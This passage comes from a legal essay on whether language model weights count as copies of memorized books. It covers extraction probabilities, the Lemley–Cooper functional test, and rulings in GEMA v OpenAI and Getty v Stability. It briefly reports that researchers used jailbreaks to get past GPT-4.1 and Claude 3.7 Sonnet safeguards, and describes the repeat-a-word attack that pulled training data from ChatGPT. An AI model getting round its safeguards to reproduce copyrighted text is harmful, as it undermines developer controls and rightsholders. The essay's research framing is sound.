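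The number is tiny partly because every passage must match exactly. On average, 100 of the 2,000 passages would differ from the original, and a difference could be as small as a comma. Someone who could recognise the errors and retry each faulty passage would need only about 2,100 attempts. A court's answer to how hard it is to extract "the book" would therefore depend heavily on whether it required an exact text and whether it allowed corrections along the way.

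The 95% figure cannot hold for every passage when the prompt is 50 tokens long, because in the 200-book study only 43% of the Harry Potter book lay in passages with a probability of at least 50%. It may describe passages found throughout the book. In the full extraction, the model also had up to 3,000 tokens of preceding text, which tends to make the right continuation more probable. If the true probabilities are lower than 95%, random sampling is even less likely to produce the whole book, and the result depends even more on beam search.

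Changing the decoding method can turn a rare output into a certain one. Suppose a model gives each of the next 50 tokens in a book a probability of 87%. Random sampling produces the passage about once in a thousand attempts, since 0.87^50 is roughly 0.1%. But the book's token is the most probable one at every step, so greedy decoding produces the passage every time.

Suppose that 49 of the tokens are almost certain and one is a surprising word with a probability of 0.1%. Random sampling again succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Greedy decoding always fails at the surprising word, and beam search fails too if enough other candidates are more probable at that point. Under the functional test, the model probably contains a copy of the passage with evenly probable words but not of the one with the surprising word. A sampling probability of 0.1% alone therefore does not show whether the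 model contains a copy of a passage. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge this, noting that 0.1% may be close to the highest probability of any continuation.

### Extraction within a fixed budget

"Relatively little effort" is vague, but effort can be defined precisely. In the matched-comparison study, Cooper and colleagues define "extractable memorization" by two conditions. The passage must be probable enough to show memorization, and a stated procedure must be able to produce it within a chosen number of attempts and with a chosen chance of success. The procedure can be random sampling or another decoding method that takes a similar amount of computation.

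They applied this definition to *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B, with a budget of 100,000 attempts per passage and a 95% chance of success:

| Measure | Share of the book |
|---|---|
| Memorized, according to the matched comparison | 68.5% |
| Extractable word for word within the budget | 12.3% |
| Extractable with up to five token changes within the budget | 18.7% |

More than half of the novel (56.2%) is therefore memorized but too improbable to extract word for word within 100,000 attempts. The functional test can give different answers for different pages of the same novel.

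The prompts come from the book itself, so these figures don't measure how hard it would be for someone to read the book through the model without already having it. Cooper and colleagues use the budget of 100,000 as an illustration and do not propose it as a legal limit. A larger or smaller budget would change the extractable share even if the model stayed the same.

The near-verbatim figure is a minimum, and it falls further below the true value at very low probabilities. A budget of 3 × 10^21 attempts is enough to reach the least probable passages that count as memorized. At that budget, the search used to produce the figure counts only 51.5% of the book as extractable in near-verbatim form, compared with 68.5% for exact text. The near-verbatim share should be at least as high as the exact share, because every exact match should also count as a near match.

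### The decision-tree argument

Lemley and Cooper defend their conclusion about rarely extracted works by picturing generation as a huge tree. The text can branch in several directions at each token. A memorized passage is one path through the tree, and a program that samples at random usually takes another.

The tree is far too large for any computer to store path by path. If the program chooses among the 40 most probable tokens at each step, there are 40^50, or about 10^80, possible continuations of 50 tokens. Lemley and Cooper compare this to the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at roughly the same figure.

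Suppose a tester runs a prompt 1,000 times and gets the book's text once. The other 999 outputs were not stored in the weights beforehand, and the model generated the matching output by the same process. Lemley and Cooper argue that if the matching output was stored, it is hard to see why the other 999 were not. It would be absurd to say that the model stores every text it could generate, so they conclude that the matching text was probably not stored either.

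Lemley and Cooper then raise a strong objection to their own argument. If the memorized text has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each of the other outputs has a probability of 1 in 100 million, the memorized text is 100,000 times as probable as any other single output. In another 1,000 attempts, it would appear about once on average. The other outputs would almost certainly all be new, since there is only about a 1% chance that even one of the original 999 would reappear. Lemley and Cooper concede that this makes it less clear that the memorized text is not a copy.

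The reply weakens their argument more than they acknowledge. They treat all 1,000 outputs alike because the model generates them in the same way. But the memorized text, unlike the other 999 or an unvisited planet in *No Man's Sky*, existed before the model did, and training made the model much more likely to generate it. A court can therefore say that the model stores the memorized text without saying that it stores the others.

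The argument would also exclude too much. The first Harry Potter book is one path through the same tree, generated token by token like any other text. If storing one path meant storing all of them, Llama 3.1 70B could not contain that book either. Lemley and Cooper avoid this result by pointing to the path's very high probability. But that is a difference of degree, and the tree doesn't show how high the probability must be for the model to contain a book.

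They also make a narrower claim, that having enough information to generate a work is different from having a copy that persists in the system. This may still be right as a matter of law, but it has to rest on an interpretation of "copy" and "fixed", because the absurdity of storing 10^80 texts does not establish it.

### One set of weights, several answers

The weights of Llama 3.1 70B are equally permanent whichever book a tester looks for. A passage with a 0.1% probability today will have the same probability next year under the same decoding rule. Lemley and Cooper's test for fixation relies partly on duration, since they say that text generated on the fly does not last long enough to be fixed. But the model also generates Harry Potter on the fly, so duration cannot distinguish that book from one that is hard to extract.

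A better defence relies on another part of the definition, which requires the embodiment to be stable enough "to permit" people to perceive or reproduce the work. One could argue that weights do not permit this in any practical sense if people must make thousands of attempts. The definition can be read that way, though a court would have to decide for itself how much difficulty is too much.

Decoding settings also affect whether memorized text appears in the output. One such setting, temperature, controls how strongly a program favours the more probable tokens. A prompt that may bring out memorized text at a low temperature produces near-random output at a very high one. Cooper and Grimmelmann say it would make no sense to conclude that the setting changes how much the model has memorized.

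The functional test can account for this if "effort" means the effort required by the best available method. Lemley and Cooper seem to mean this, because they count a passage as easy to extract if beam search returns it, even if random sampling rarely does. On this reading, the number of rarely extracted works shrinks as methods improve. The near-verbatim study by Cooper and colleagues has already reduced that number, because it found that many supposed failures were close variants of the original. Lemley and Cooper accept that such findings put more works in the same position as Harry Potter.

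The answer for a particular file can therefore change without anyone altering the file. In late 2023, a team led by Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT 3.5 to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. The model did so for a while, then began to produce other text, some of it copied from its training data. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 training examples for about $200. Cooper and Grimmelmann describe the model as having memorized this text all along. On a literal reading of the functional test, however, a model might not contain a copy of a text until someone discovers how to extract it.

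Lemley and Cooper accept that whether a model contains a copy depends on the state of extraction research, and they think future methods will probably extract more. But a company infringes, if at all, by making a copy, so it would be strange if a model trained in 2024 became a copy because of a technique published in 2026.

The obvious solution is to treat ease of extraction as evidence that the model contains a copy. New research then reveals a copy that was there from the start, much as a new forensic test can reveal an old crime. Lemley and Cooper sometimes write this way, calling the question evidentiary and describing ease of generation as evidence that the work is latent in the model.

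This solution undermines their conclusion about rarely extracted works. If ease of extraction is only evidence, a court can also rely on other evidence, such as the matched comparison, which can show that a passage is in the weights even when extracting it takes thousands of attempts. To say that there is still no copy, Lemley and Cooper have to make ease of extraction part of what "copy" means, and then whether an unchanged file contains a copy depends on the latest research. They treat ease of extraction both ways, and the two lead to different results in exactly the cases in dispute.

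A court could limit the problem by considering only the extraction methods that existed when the defendant made the alleged copy. It would then judge a company that trained a model in 2024 by the methods of 2024. But if another company downloaded the same weights in 2026, the court would apply the methods of 2026 and might find that this company had copied the book, even if the first had not.

### Cooper and Grimmelmann's broader view

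Cooper and Grimmelmann avoid these difficulties by giving effort a much smaller role. For them, a model is a copy of a work if someone can reconstruct enough of the work from it by any means. They imagine a jukebox that plays the chosen record half the time and otherwise does nothing. It would be absurd, they say, to deny that the jukebox contains the recording. Reliability is always a matter of degree, because no machine works every time. Even an ordinary jukebox sometimes breaks down, and a cosmic ray can corrupt an MP3 file as it plays.

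They think the probability must be high enough to rule out coincidence, so they also reject the opposite extreme, that any probability above zero is enough.

Lemley and Cooper agree that ruling out coincidence is the right standard for memorization, but they argue that it is not enough to establish a legal copy. The table applies the two views to several kinds of passage.

| Passage | Functional test | Cooper and Grimmelmann |
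|---|---|---|
| A short prompt reliably produces it | Copy | Copy |
| Probability of 0.1%, and beam search returns it | Probably a copy | Copy |
| Probability of 0.1%, and beam search misses it | Probably no copy | Copy |
| Probability of 10^-20, but too high to be coincidence | No copy | Unclear |
| Nobody has extracted it, and no test shows memorization | No copy on present evidence | Unknown |

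The statute's phrase "later developed" gives the broader view some support. Cooper and Grimmelmann read it to mean that a work can be present in a copy before anyone knows how to extract it, which is hard to reconcile with a test based on today's extraction methods.

But the broader view doesn't clearly settle whether a model contains a passage that it would produce with a probability of only 10^-20. Cooper and Grimmelmann sometimes ask whether the probability is high enough to rule out coincidence, and sometimes whether it is "realistic" or high enough to work reliably. The two standards may have seemed much the same when they wrote. Later matched comparisons showed that they differ, because coincidence can be ruled out even for passages that nobody could extract in the lifetime of the universe. Either the model is a copy of those passages too, or the broader view needs a practical limit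 of its own.

The functional test works better here. It seems odd to call an object a copy of a text that no feasible number of attempts would extract. A court could accept that point without going as far as Lemley and Cooper, who require that extraction take "relatively little effort". For example, it could find no copy when the probability of extraction is 10^-20 but still find one when it is 0.1%.

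Cooper and Grimmelmann expect the frequency with which a model produces a work to matter mainly after a court has decided whether there is a copy, when it considers fair use or chooses a remedy.

### Whose effort, and how much

Lemley and Cooper do not set a maximum number of attempts for extraction to count as easy. They treat a handful as easy and thousands as probably too many, which leaves a wide range between. The count can also be misleading because attempts can be automated. A person typing one prompt a minute would need about 50 hours to make 3,000 attempts. A program would need three seconds at a thousand attempts per second, the rate Cooper and colleagues use in one of their calculations.

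Sampling a 100,000-token novel in which every passage has a probability of 0.1% would take roughly two million attempts, or about 33 minutes at the same rate. In Lemley and Cooper's own example, someone who doesn't own the book could still recognise the correct passage among the outputs because it would probably repeat. In 5,000 attempts, a text with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 96% chance of appearing at least twice. If every other text has a probability of no more than 1 in 100 million, the chance that any of them appears twice is at most about 12%. The correct passage will not always stand out this clearly in real outputs, but anyone who can write a short program can easily make a thousand attempts.

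How easily a book can be extracted depends on skill as well as time. Lemley and Cooper report experiments by Ahmed Ahmed, Cooper and two colleagues on four commercial models from 2025. The researchers needed jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, to extract books from GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3. Extraction might therefore be difficult for an ordinary customer but easy for a specialist, although anyone can paste an existing jailbreak in seconds, even if an expert needed weeks to discover it.

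The outcome of a case can depend on who is assumed to be extracting the work. If the standard is an ordinary chatbot user, beam search is mostly irrelevant, because such a user usually can't choose the decoding rule. If the standard is a researcher with full access to the weights, many more works will count as copies. Lemley and Cooper's own examples suggest the researcher standard, since they ran Llama 3.1 70B directly, used code they had written, and treated the result as showing what the model contains.

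The test should measure the effort of extracting the work from the model by itself, without any filters that block copyrighted text. A company may run a set of weights behind such filters while someone else runs the identical weights without them. If the filters counted, the other drive could be a copy of a novel while the company's drive was not, even though both held the same data. To apply the test to a closed model, a plaintiff would need access to the weights or at least to the model's probabilities.

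A workable test would have to limit what the person supplies as well as the number of attempts. Otherwise, a chatbot would count as containing any page that a user could paste into a prompt and ask it to repeat. Additional training is harder to classify. It can expose memorized books, but Lemley and Cooper point out that it changes the weights, so the tester is no longer examining the model the company released. They do not say whether such training would count toward the effort of extracting a work from the original model.

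### Early responses

Writers Bloc, a company that tracks the unauthorised use of writing on behalf of journalists and publishers, responded to the article in its newsletter. It praises Lemley and Cooper for refusing the easy answer of either side, and concludes that their evidence refutes both the AI industry's claim that models store nothing and some rightsholders' claim that models contain everything.

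The newsletter presents the gap between Harry Potter and *Sandman Slim* as the central problem for publishers. A publisher that extracts one of its books from a model cannot infer that the model contains the others. Testing every title would be expensive. Lemley and Cooper report that the 200-book study used more than a year of GPU time to test about 0.1% of Books3.

Lemley and Cooper say that beam search can often retrieve a passage reliably even when random sampling would take a thousand attempts. The newsletter's simpler summary, in which a model that needs a thousand tries holds only ingredients, also shows how easily readers could turn the functional test into a fixed number.

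Writers Bloc also says that some of the authors work with large technology companies, which would benefit if courts looked only at outputs. The article discloses only Lemley's past work for AI companies. Writers Bloc has its own commercial interest, since it sells a service that helps rightsholders find and license uses of their work. Its newsletter mostly explains the legal argument and does not challenge the reasoning behind the functional test.

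## How courts have answered so far

The functional test is a prediction of how American judges will rule, but European courts were the first to decide whether a particular model contains copies of particular works. On 4 November 2025, a London court found no copies of photographs in an image generator. A week later, a Munich court found copies of song lyrics in two of OpenAI's models. Both cases have gone to appeal.

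### Nine song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, the German collecting society for music rights, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The songs include "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach, "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer and "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. GEMA argued that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics without a licence, and that the models had memorized them and could reproduce them almost word for word.

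The evidence in the Munich case was much simpler than the experiments on Harry Potter. Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich* reports that ChatGPT produced the lyrics when given only a song's title and asked for its words or chorus. The court also relied on computer science research showing that training data can remain in a model's parameters and be extracted from them.

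A song title supplies only a few words of a lyric, so the rest had to come from somewhere else. Coincidence can't seriously explain a long match, but a web search could. A page from a search works like a page pasted into the prompt, so anyone testing a chatbot for memorization has to make sure it isn't searching.

The court rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify the specific parts of the text stored in the models. No plaintiff can currently do this, so if the law required it, a developer would never lose on this point, however reliably its model reproduced a song's lyrics.

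### Why the Munich court called memorization a reproduction

The Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by memorizing lyrics in its models and by delivering them to users. It treated each as an act of reproduction, according to Meese (2025) in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*. The finding about the models would therefore matter even if ChatGPT stopped displaying the lyrics.

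EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", whether temporary or permanent, in whole or in part. Chambers reports that the court applied this to weights, holding that text can be fixed in mathematical form, including as probability values, and that doing so can be a reproduction. The U.S. Copyright Office had reasoned similarly earlier in 2025.

A plaintiff in Munich, unlike one in the United States, doesn't have to show that an embodiment lasts for more than a transitory time, because the European wording covers even temporary reproductions. EU law deals with brief technical copies through a separate exception. But the European wording doesn't settle whether weights contain a text that the model outputs only once in a thousand attempts. The Munich case did not raise that problem, because the model produced the nine lyrics in response to simple questions.

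The court also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the lyrics that appeared on users' screens. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, which cites the court's press release, the court reasoned that OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, while the users had typed only simple prompts. This reasoning is weaker if a user spends hours devising a jailbreak. Even then, the user's effort would affect only responsibility for the output, because the user had no part in training the model.

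### Why the text-and-data-mining exception did not help

OpenAI's main defence was a copyright exception with no direct equivalent in US law. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which Germany implemented as section 44b of its Copyright Act, lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically for information such as patterns and trends. Rightsholders can opt out, and people who make copies may keep them only as long as the analysis requires.

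The court held that the exception did not cover the memorized lyrics. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* says the models "permanently memorize" the lyrics, which goes beyond transient analysis. A developer that copies a song to count its words doesn't need the copy afterwards, but a model that has memorized the song retains the lyrics and can reproduce them for anyone who asks.

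Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Meese takes it to mean that the exception covers copies made while assembling a training dataset but not the training itself. De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* reads it more narrowly, so that the exception may cover training too, as long as the model doesn't memorize protected works. The difference matters for a novel like *Sandman Slim*, which was in Llama's training data but has not been extracted by testers despite their attempts. The narrower reading fits the court's reasoning better, because an objection to permanent memorization doesn't apply to a model that has memorized nothing.

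For the same reason, some early summaries oversimplified the judgment when they described it as a ban on unlicensed training. The court was dealing with nine songs that it had found in the models. Even under this narrower reading, developers would not know until after training, and perhaps not even then, whether the exception had covered what they did, because they generally can't predict which works a model will memorize.

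### What the court ordered, and the appeal

GEMA won an injunction, damages and a right to information from OpenAI, but lost one claim. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) describes it as a complaint that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters and so violated their personality rights. That claim shows that ChatGPT did not always reproduce the lyrics perfectly. The court still found that their original elements remained recognisable, so it did not require an exact match.

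Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the injunction bars OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics and from storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. Because the storage ban follows from the finding about the models, OpenAI could not comply with it just by filtering lyrics out of ChatGPT's answers.

The ban also shows why plaintiffs care where a copy is located. Copyright is territorial, so a country's law generally applies only to copying within its borders. If a model contains a song, a company that puts the model on a German server makes a copy in Germany, even if it trained the model elsewhere.

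The judgment is under appeal at the Munich Higher Regional Court. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025) notes that the first court saw no need to ask the EU Court of Justice for guidance. The appeal court could still do so.

### Photographs in Stable Diffusion

In the London case, Getty Images, a picture agency, initially accused Stability AI of copying its photographs to train Stable Diffusion and of reproducing them in the generator's output. Getty eventually accepted that it had no evidence of any training in the United Kingdom. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* records that Getty dropped its claims about training and outputs, and that its database right claim ended with them. Getty's only remaining claim, apart from a trade mark dispute, was about the model.

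That claim was for secondary infringement, which concerns people who deal in infringing copies that someone else may have made. The typical case involves a trader who imports pirated books. Popple and Acton (2026) set out what Getty had to prove under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988:

- Stability had imported or distributed an "article" in the United Kingdom.
- The article was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs.
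- Stability knew this or had reason to believe it.

The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that a model can in principle be an article even if it is only data, the law firm CMS reports. The claim against Stability failed because she found that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy.

The parties disagreed about how to read the Act's definition, under which an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that making Stable Diffusion's weights involved copying its photographs, which would have infringed if it had happened in the United Kingdom. The finished weights were therefore an infringing copy, Getty argued, whether or not they still contained any photograph. Tobitt (2025) summarizes Getty's position as being that an "infringing copy" does not mean that "an actual copy needs to have been made".

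Smith held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. Suppose a French company photocopies a novel without permission, uses the photocopy to write a short summary of the plot, throws the photocopy away and ships the summary to London. The photocopying would have infringed if it had happened in London. On Getty's reading, the summary is arguably an infringing copy of the novel even though it contains none of the novel's text, but on Smith's reading it is not.

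Her reading fits the ordinary meaning of "copy" better. It also means a company can do all its copying abroad and then bring the finished model into the United Kingdom. The owners of the training material may have no claim there unless the model has retained their works or reproduces them. Parliament might well want to close that gap, but it is hard to read the 1988 definition as already closing it.

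### What the London court found in the weights

Once Smith had decided that an infringing copy must be a copy, the outcome depended on what the weights contained. According to Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Smith found on the evidence that the weights never contained or stored any infringing copies of Getty's photographs. Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, also treats this finding as central to the decision.

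Lemley and Cooper quote a passage of the judgment stating that "the model weights do not directly store the pixel values" of billions of training images, and that a single image has only a limited effect on the weights. Both statements are true of the training data in general, but neither shows that a particular photograph is absent from the model. A JPEG file also contains a picture without directly storing its pixel values. A single image may have little effect on average but a large effect if it appears in the training data hundreds of times.

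Stable Diffusion clearly did memorize some pictures. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who extracted the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz in 2023, tested 350,000 of the most heavily duplicated images in the training data and generated 500 pictures for each. They found about a hundred near-copies, or roughly one for every 3,500 images tested. The rate would probably be much lower for images that appeared only once, but the copies show that a general account of how the model learns isn't enough to determine whether it has memorized a given picture.

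This limits what the case can show more than it reflects badly on the judge. Getty's remaining claim did not require any photograph to be in the weights, and Getty had dropped its claim about outputs, where evidence of extraction would have been most useful. The judgment is therefore good authority on the meaning of "infringing copy" but weaker evidence about what image models retain.

### Getty's appeal

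Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. She thought the appeal had a real prospect of success because it raised a pure question of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" (quoted in Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*). She refused Stability permission to appeal the limited trade mark findings against it, so Stability would have to ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. The Court of Appeal does not appear to have published a judgment on Getty's appeal yet.

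The appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy", not the contents of Stable Diffusion. If Getty wins, English law will treat some models as infringing copies even though they contain no copies. That would help rightsholders more than the Munich judgment does, because they would no longer need to show memorization. It would not answer Lemley and Cooper's question, because the court could rule for Getty without deciding whether the weights contain any photographs.

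### Whether the two judgments conflict

The two cases had little in common, as the table shows, although one court seems at first sight to have decided that models contain copies and the other that they don't.

| | Munich | London |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Nine song lyrics | Photographs |
| Models | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Stable Diffusion |
| Legal question | Did OpenAI reproduce the lyrics in the models and the outputs? | Was an imported model an "infringing copy"? |
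| Evidence from outputs | Lyrics that ChatGPT produced from simple questions | Getty had dropped its claim about outputs |
| Finding about the weights | They contain the lyrics | They never stored the photographs |

Lemley and Cooper likewise note that the English court considered a different kind of model and different evidence. The two courts' factual findings can both be true, because GPT-4 could have memorized "Atemlos" even if Stable Diffusion has not memorized a particular Getty photograph. Lyrics are also easier to memorize than most photographs because they are short and the same words may appear on hundreds of websites.

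The judgments may still conflict in their reasoning. The Munich court held that it does not matter if a model holds a text only as probability values. The courts agree if the London judgment's remark about pixel values means only that Stable Diffusion had not retained the photographs. They disagree if it means that information held as statistical relationships can never be a stored copy, and on that point the comparison with a JPEG file supports the Munich court.

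The functional test, under which a model contains only what someone can get out of it with little effort, would probably give the same results as the courts reached in both cases. The lyrics are very easy to extract, since a user needs only a title. On the evidence in Getty's case, the model would not contain copies of its photographs, because nobody had shown that a prompt could produce them. The copyright owner of the Lotz photograph might do better against the same model, because researchers obtained that photograph by typing Lotz's name.

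The Munich judgment therefore fits Lemley and Cooper's prediction but supports it only modestly. The court described the lyrics as "reproducibly" contained in the models, and according to Chambers, the simple prompts were decisive. Both points suggest that ease of extraction mattered. But Cooper and Grimmelmann's broader view, that a model is a copy of anything it has memorized, gives the same result for these songs. Only a case about a work that takes thousands of attempts to extract could show which approach a court prefers, and neither European case involved such a work.

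### The EU Court of Justice and *Like Company v. Google*

The EU's highest court, whose ruling would bind the judges in Munich, now has its first case on generative AI. The publisher Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news portals, sued Google, claiming that it trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the publisher's articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the claim relies on a special EU right for press publishers, not on copyright in the articles.

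Gemini's answers in this case are poor evidence of what is in its weights. Gemini can fetch articles from the web while it answers a question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, so a sentence it repeats from an article may have come from the publisher's website rather than from the weights. In Like Company's main example, a user asked for a summary of an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo reports that Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and 15 metres wide, which the article did not mention. This invented detail gives no reason to think the model had memorized the article.

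Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, published an opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he recommends that the judges refuse to answer the two questions about training. Nothing shows that Google used Like Company's articles to train the models, and in his view training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers. If the judges follow this advice, they will not rule in this case on whether a model is a copy.

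In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) discusses both training and the trained model, although he describes these matters as hypothetical and warns that he will "sometimes express a provisional view only". He concludes that the text-and-data-mining exception generally permits the use of protected works for training.

OpenAI can use that conclusion in its appeal, but the conclusion doesn't necessarily contradict the Munich judgment. On the narrower reading of that judgment, training is normally lawful and falls outside the exception only when a model memorizes a protected work, which is compatible with a general rule in favour of training. The conclusion and the judgment would conflict if the exception also covered works that remain in the finished model. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the court, whose judges were only beginning their deliberations in November.

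### Why US courts rejected the derivative-work claims

American plaintiffs first made a broader claim, that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. If that were right, an author would need to prove only that a developer had trained on the book, and would not have to show what the model had retained, which is difficult.

Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta, arguing that the Llama models were infringing derivative works because the models could not function without the expressive information Meta had extracted from their books. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed this claim in November 2023. The Copyright Act defines a derivative work as one that recasts, transforms or adapts an earlier work, and he saw no way to understand the models as a recasting or adaptation of any of the books.

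The rule behind such decisions appears in *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984), in which a playwright claimed that the film *E.T.* derived from her musical. The Ninth Circuit held that a work is derivative only if it is substantially similar to protected expression in the original. Lemley and Cooper conclude that plaintiffs can't use the derivative-work right to get around the limits on the right to make copies, since infringing either right requires the same similarity.

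The broad theory also doesn't depend on what a model has retained. Under it, Llama would be as much a derivative work of *Sandman Slim* as of Harry Potter, even though testers could extract only Harry Potter.

Courts have given a similar answer when plaintiffs applied the theory to outputs. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), authors alleged that every output of OpenAI's language models was an infringing derivative work because OpenAI had trained the models on their books. The judge dismissed the claim. In May 2026, a federal judge in New York did the same in *Justice v. Uncharted Labs*, a case against the company behind the music generator Udio. Neither decision prevents a plaintiff from suing over a particular output that closely resembles a work.

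The derivative-work theory is stronger for an author whose book a model has memorized, because that author can show the similarity that the other plaintiffs lacked. In most such cases, though, the author could simply call the model a copy. The theory might help if a court decided that a memorized book was not "fixed" in the weights, but the parties would probably have a similar argument about the form that the Ninth Circuit required in *Micro Star*.

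### The 2024 ruling in *Andersen v. Stability AI*

The first ruling in *Andersen*, in October 2023, also went against the plaintiffs, a group of visual artists who had sued Stability AI and other companies over Stable Diffusion. They alleged, among other things, that the model contained "compressed copies" of the training images. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the case but let the artists amend their complaint. He told them to explain what a compressed copy was and, if they meant that the model held mathematical methods for reconstructing the images, to say so and give supporting facts.

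The artists filed a new complaint that relied on research into extraction and on Emad Mostaque's remark about compression. This led Judge Orrick to let the claim continue in August 2024. He reasoned that if the model contained the works in mathematical form, they would simply be fixed in a different medium from the original.

The two rulings are consistent, because the artists had not explained in 2023 how the model could contain their pictures, and in 2024 they offered a plausible explanation. Orrick did not find that Stable Diffusion contained any image, and he did not say how easy it would have to be to extract an image for the model to count as containing it.

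Lemley and Cooper write in their article that US courts "have not yet confronted the issue of whether the model is a copy". That is too strong, because in the 2024 ruling Orrick considered whether weights could legally be a copy and refused to rule it out. Their statement is right only if "confronted" means "decided". Their footnote to it cites the 2023 *Andersen* decision, which fits their point, but not the 2024 ruling.

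Orrick's reasoning also counts slightly against Lemley and Cooper's prediction. He treated a mathematical representation as a possible form of fixation without asking how reliably the model produced the image, which is closer to the Copyright Office's approach than to a test based on effort. But this is weak evidence of what he would decide after a trial, because the artists only had to state a plausible claim. Stability could still argue that an image the model almost never produces is not fixed in any useful sense.

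In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), another California judge, William Alsup, assumed without deciding that Anthropic's models had retained compressed copies of the authors' books, as the authors contended. He still held that training the models was fair use. The authors did not claim that Anthropic's product had given users infringing text, so he did not have to decide what would happen if it output a memorized book.

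## What follows if a model is a copy

Whether the model is a copy matters much more if a court rejects the fair use defence that Judge Alsup accepted, or judges the weights separately from the training data.

### Infringement without any output

A developer that makes an unauthorised copy of a protected work commits prima facie infringement, which means it infringes unless a defence applies. If Llama 3.1 70B is a copy of *1984*, Meta committed prima facie infringement by training it, even if no user ever asks for a line of the novel. Lemley and Cooper rely on the word "reproduced" in the statutory definition of a copy, because duplicating the weights can reproduce the book even if nobody ever reads it from them.

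Lawyers have repeatedly argued that copyright should ignore copies that never communicate anything to a person, and courts have generally rejected the argument. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a software company had copied Sega's game code only to learn how to make compatible games. The Ninth Circuit held that such intermediate copies can infringe, although it excused these as fair use. In *Thoroughbred Software v. Dice* (2007), the Sixth Circuit calculated damages for software copies that nobody had used. Lemley and Cooper cite one possible exception, a 2013 Ninth Circuit opinion suggesting that merely storing material no one can access is unlikely to infringe.

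A copy of part of a book can also infringe if the part contains more than a trivial amount of protected expression. This matters because models usually retain parts of books rather than whole books. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was below 2% for most titles in the 200-book study, but 2% of a 300-page novel is six pages. A plaintiff would still have to show what those pages contain. Models often memorize the copyright notice, which is nearly the same in many books, and Lemley and Cooper note that this doesn't infringe. Facts and quotations from other writers also don't count as the book's protected expression.

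### Copying and distributing the weights

On this view, each copy of the weights is also a copy of every book in them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep many copies of a model on their own servers, and each copy might infringe, but the companies do not release the weights. Meta publishes its Llama weights, so anyone who downloads Llama 3.1 70B would make another copy of *1984*. Meta may also infringe the separate right to distribute copies to the public.

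Someone who downloads the model can infringe without knowing what the file contains, because direct infringement under US law doesn't require knowledge or intent. A small firm that installed Llama to summarise its emails would be liable on the same basis as a firm that downloaded it to get the novel. If the developer is abroad, as with Alibaba's Qwen models, American users may be the easiest for a US plaintiff to sue.

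Lemley and Cooper conclude that open-weight developers may face higher damages than closed ones, although they see no policy reason for the difference. The rules on damages reduce the gap somewhat. A copyright owner can claim its losses and the infringer's profits, or choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, rising to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Statutory damages depend on the number of works and not the number of copies. If a model contained copies of 2,000 eligible books, its developer would face between $1.5 million and $60 million, or up to $300 million for wilful infringement, whether ten people had downloaded the model or ten million. (Owners generally qualify only if they registered the work before the infringement began.)

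Downloads still add to the risk. They can push an award towards the top of the range, and they create new defendants. They also give plaintiffs more time to sue, because the three-year limit runs separately from each act of infringement, and every new copy is a new act.

### Destroying the model

A court can also forbid further infringement and order the destruction of infringing copies. In its complaint against Microsoft and OpenAI, the *New York Times* asks for the destruction of all GPT and other language models "that incorporate Times Works", along with the training sets. *The Atlantic* notes that such an order could force a company to retrain its models from scratch on licensed material.

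Section 503 of the Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies but does not require it, and Lemley and Cooper think there are good equitable reasons to refuse. They don't list the reasons, but an obvious one is that destruction would be disproportionate, since a model that contains a few thousand books also has many uses unrelated to them. A judge could award damages instead, or give the developer time to replace the model. But no developer could be sure that a judge would refuse, so asking for destruction gives plaintiffs leverage in settlement talks.

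Ordering the destruction of a model would work badly for open-weight models, because a court order binds only the defendant and those acting with it. An order could stop Meta from distributing Llama 3.1, but it would not cover copies that unrelated people have already downloaded.

Even if a model is not a copy, a plaintiff whose book appears in its outputs could still ask a court to destroy the model under section 503, which also covers tools for making infringing copies.

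### Removing a book from the weights

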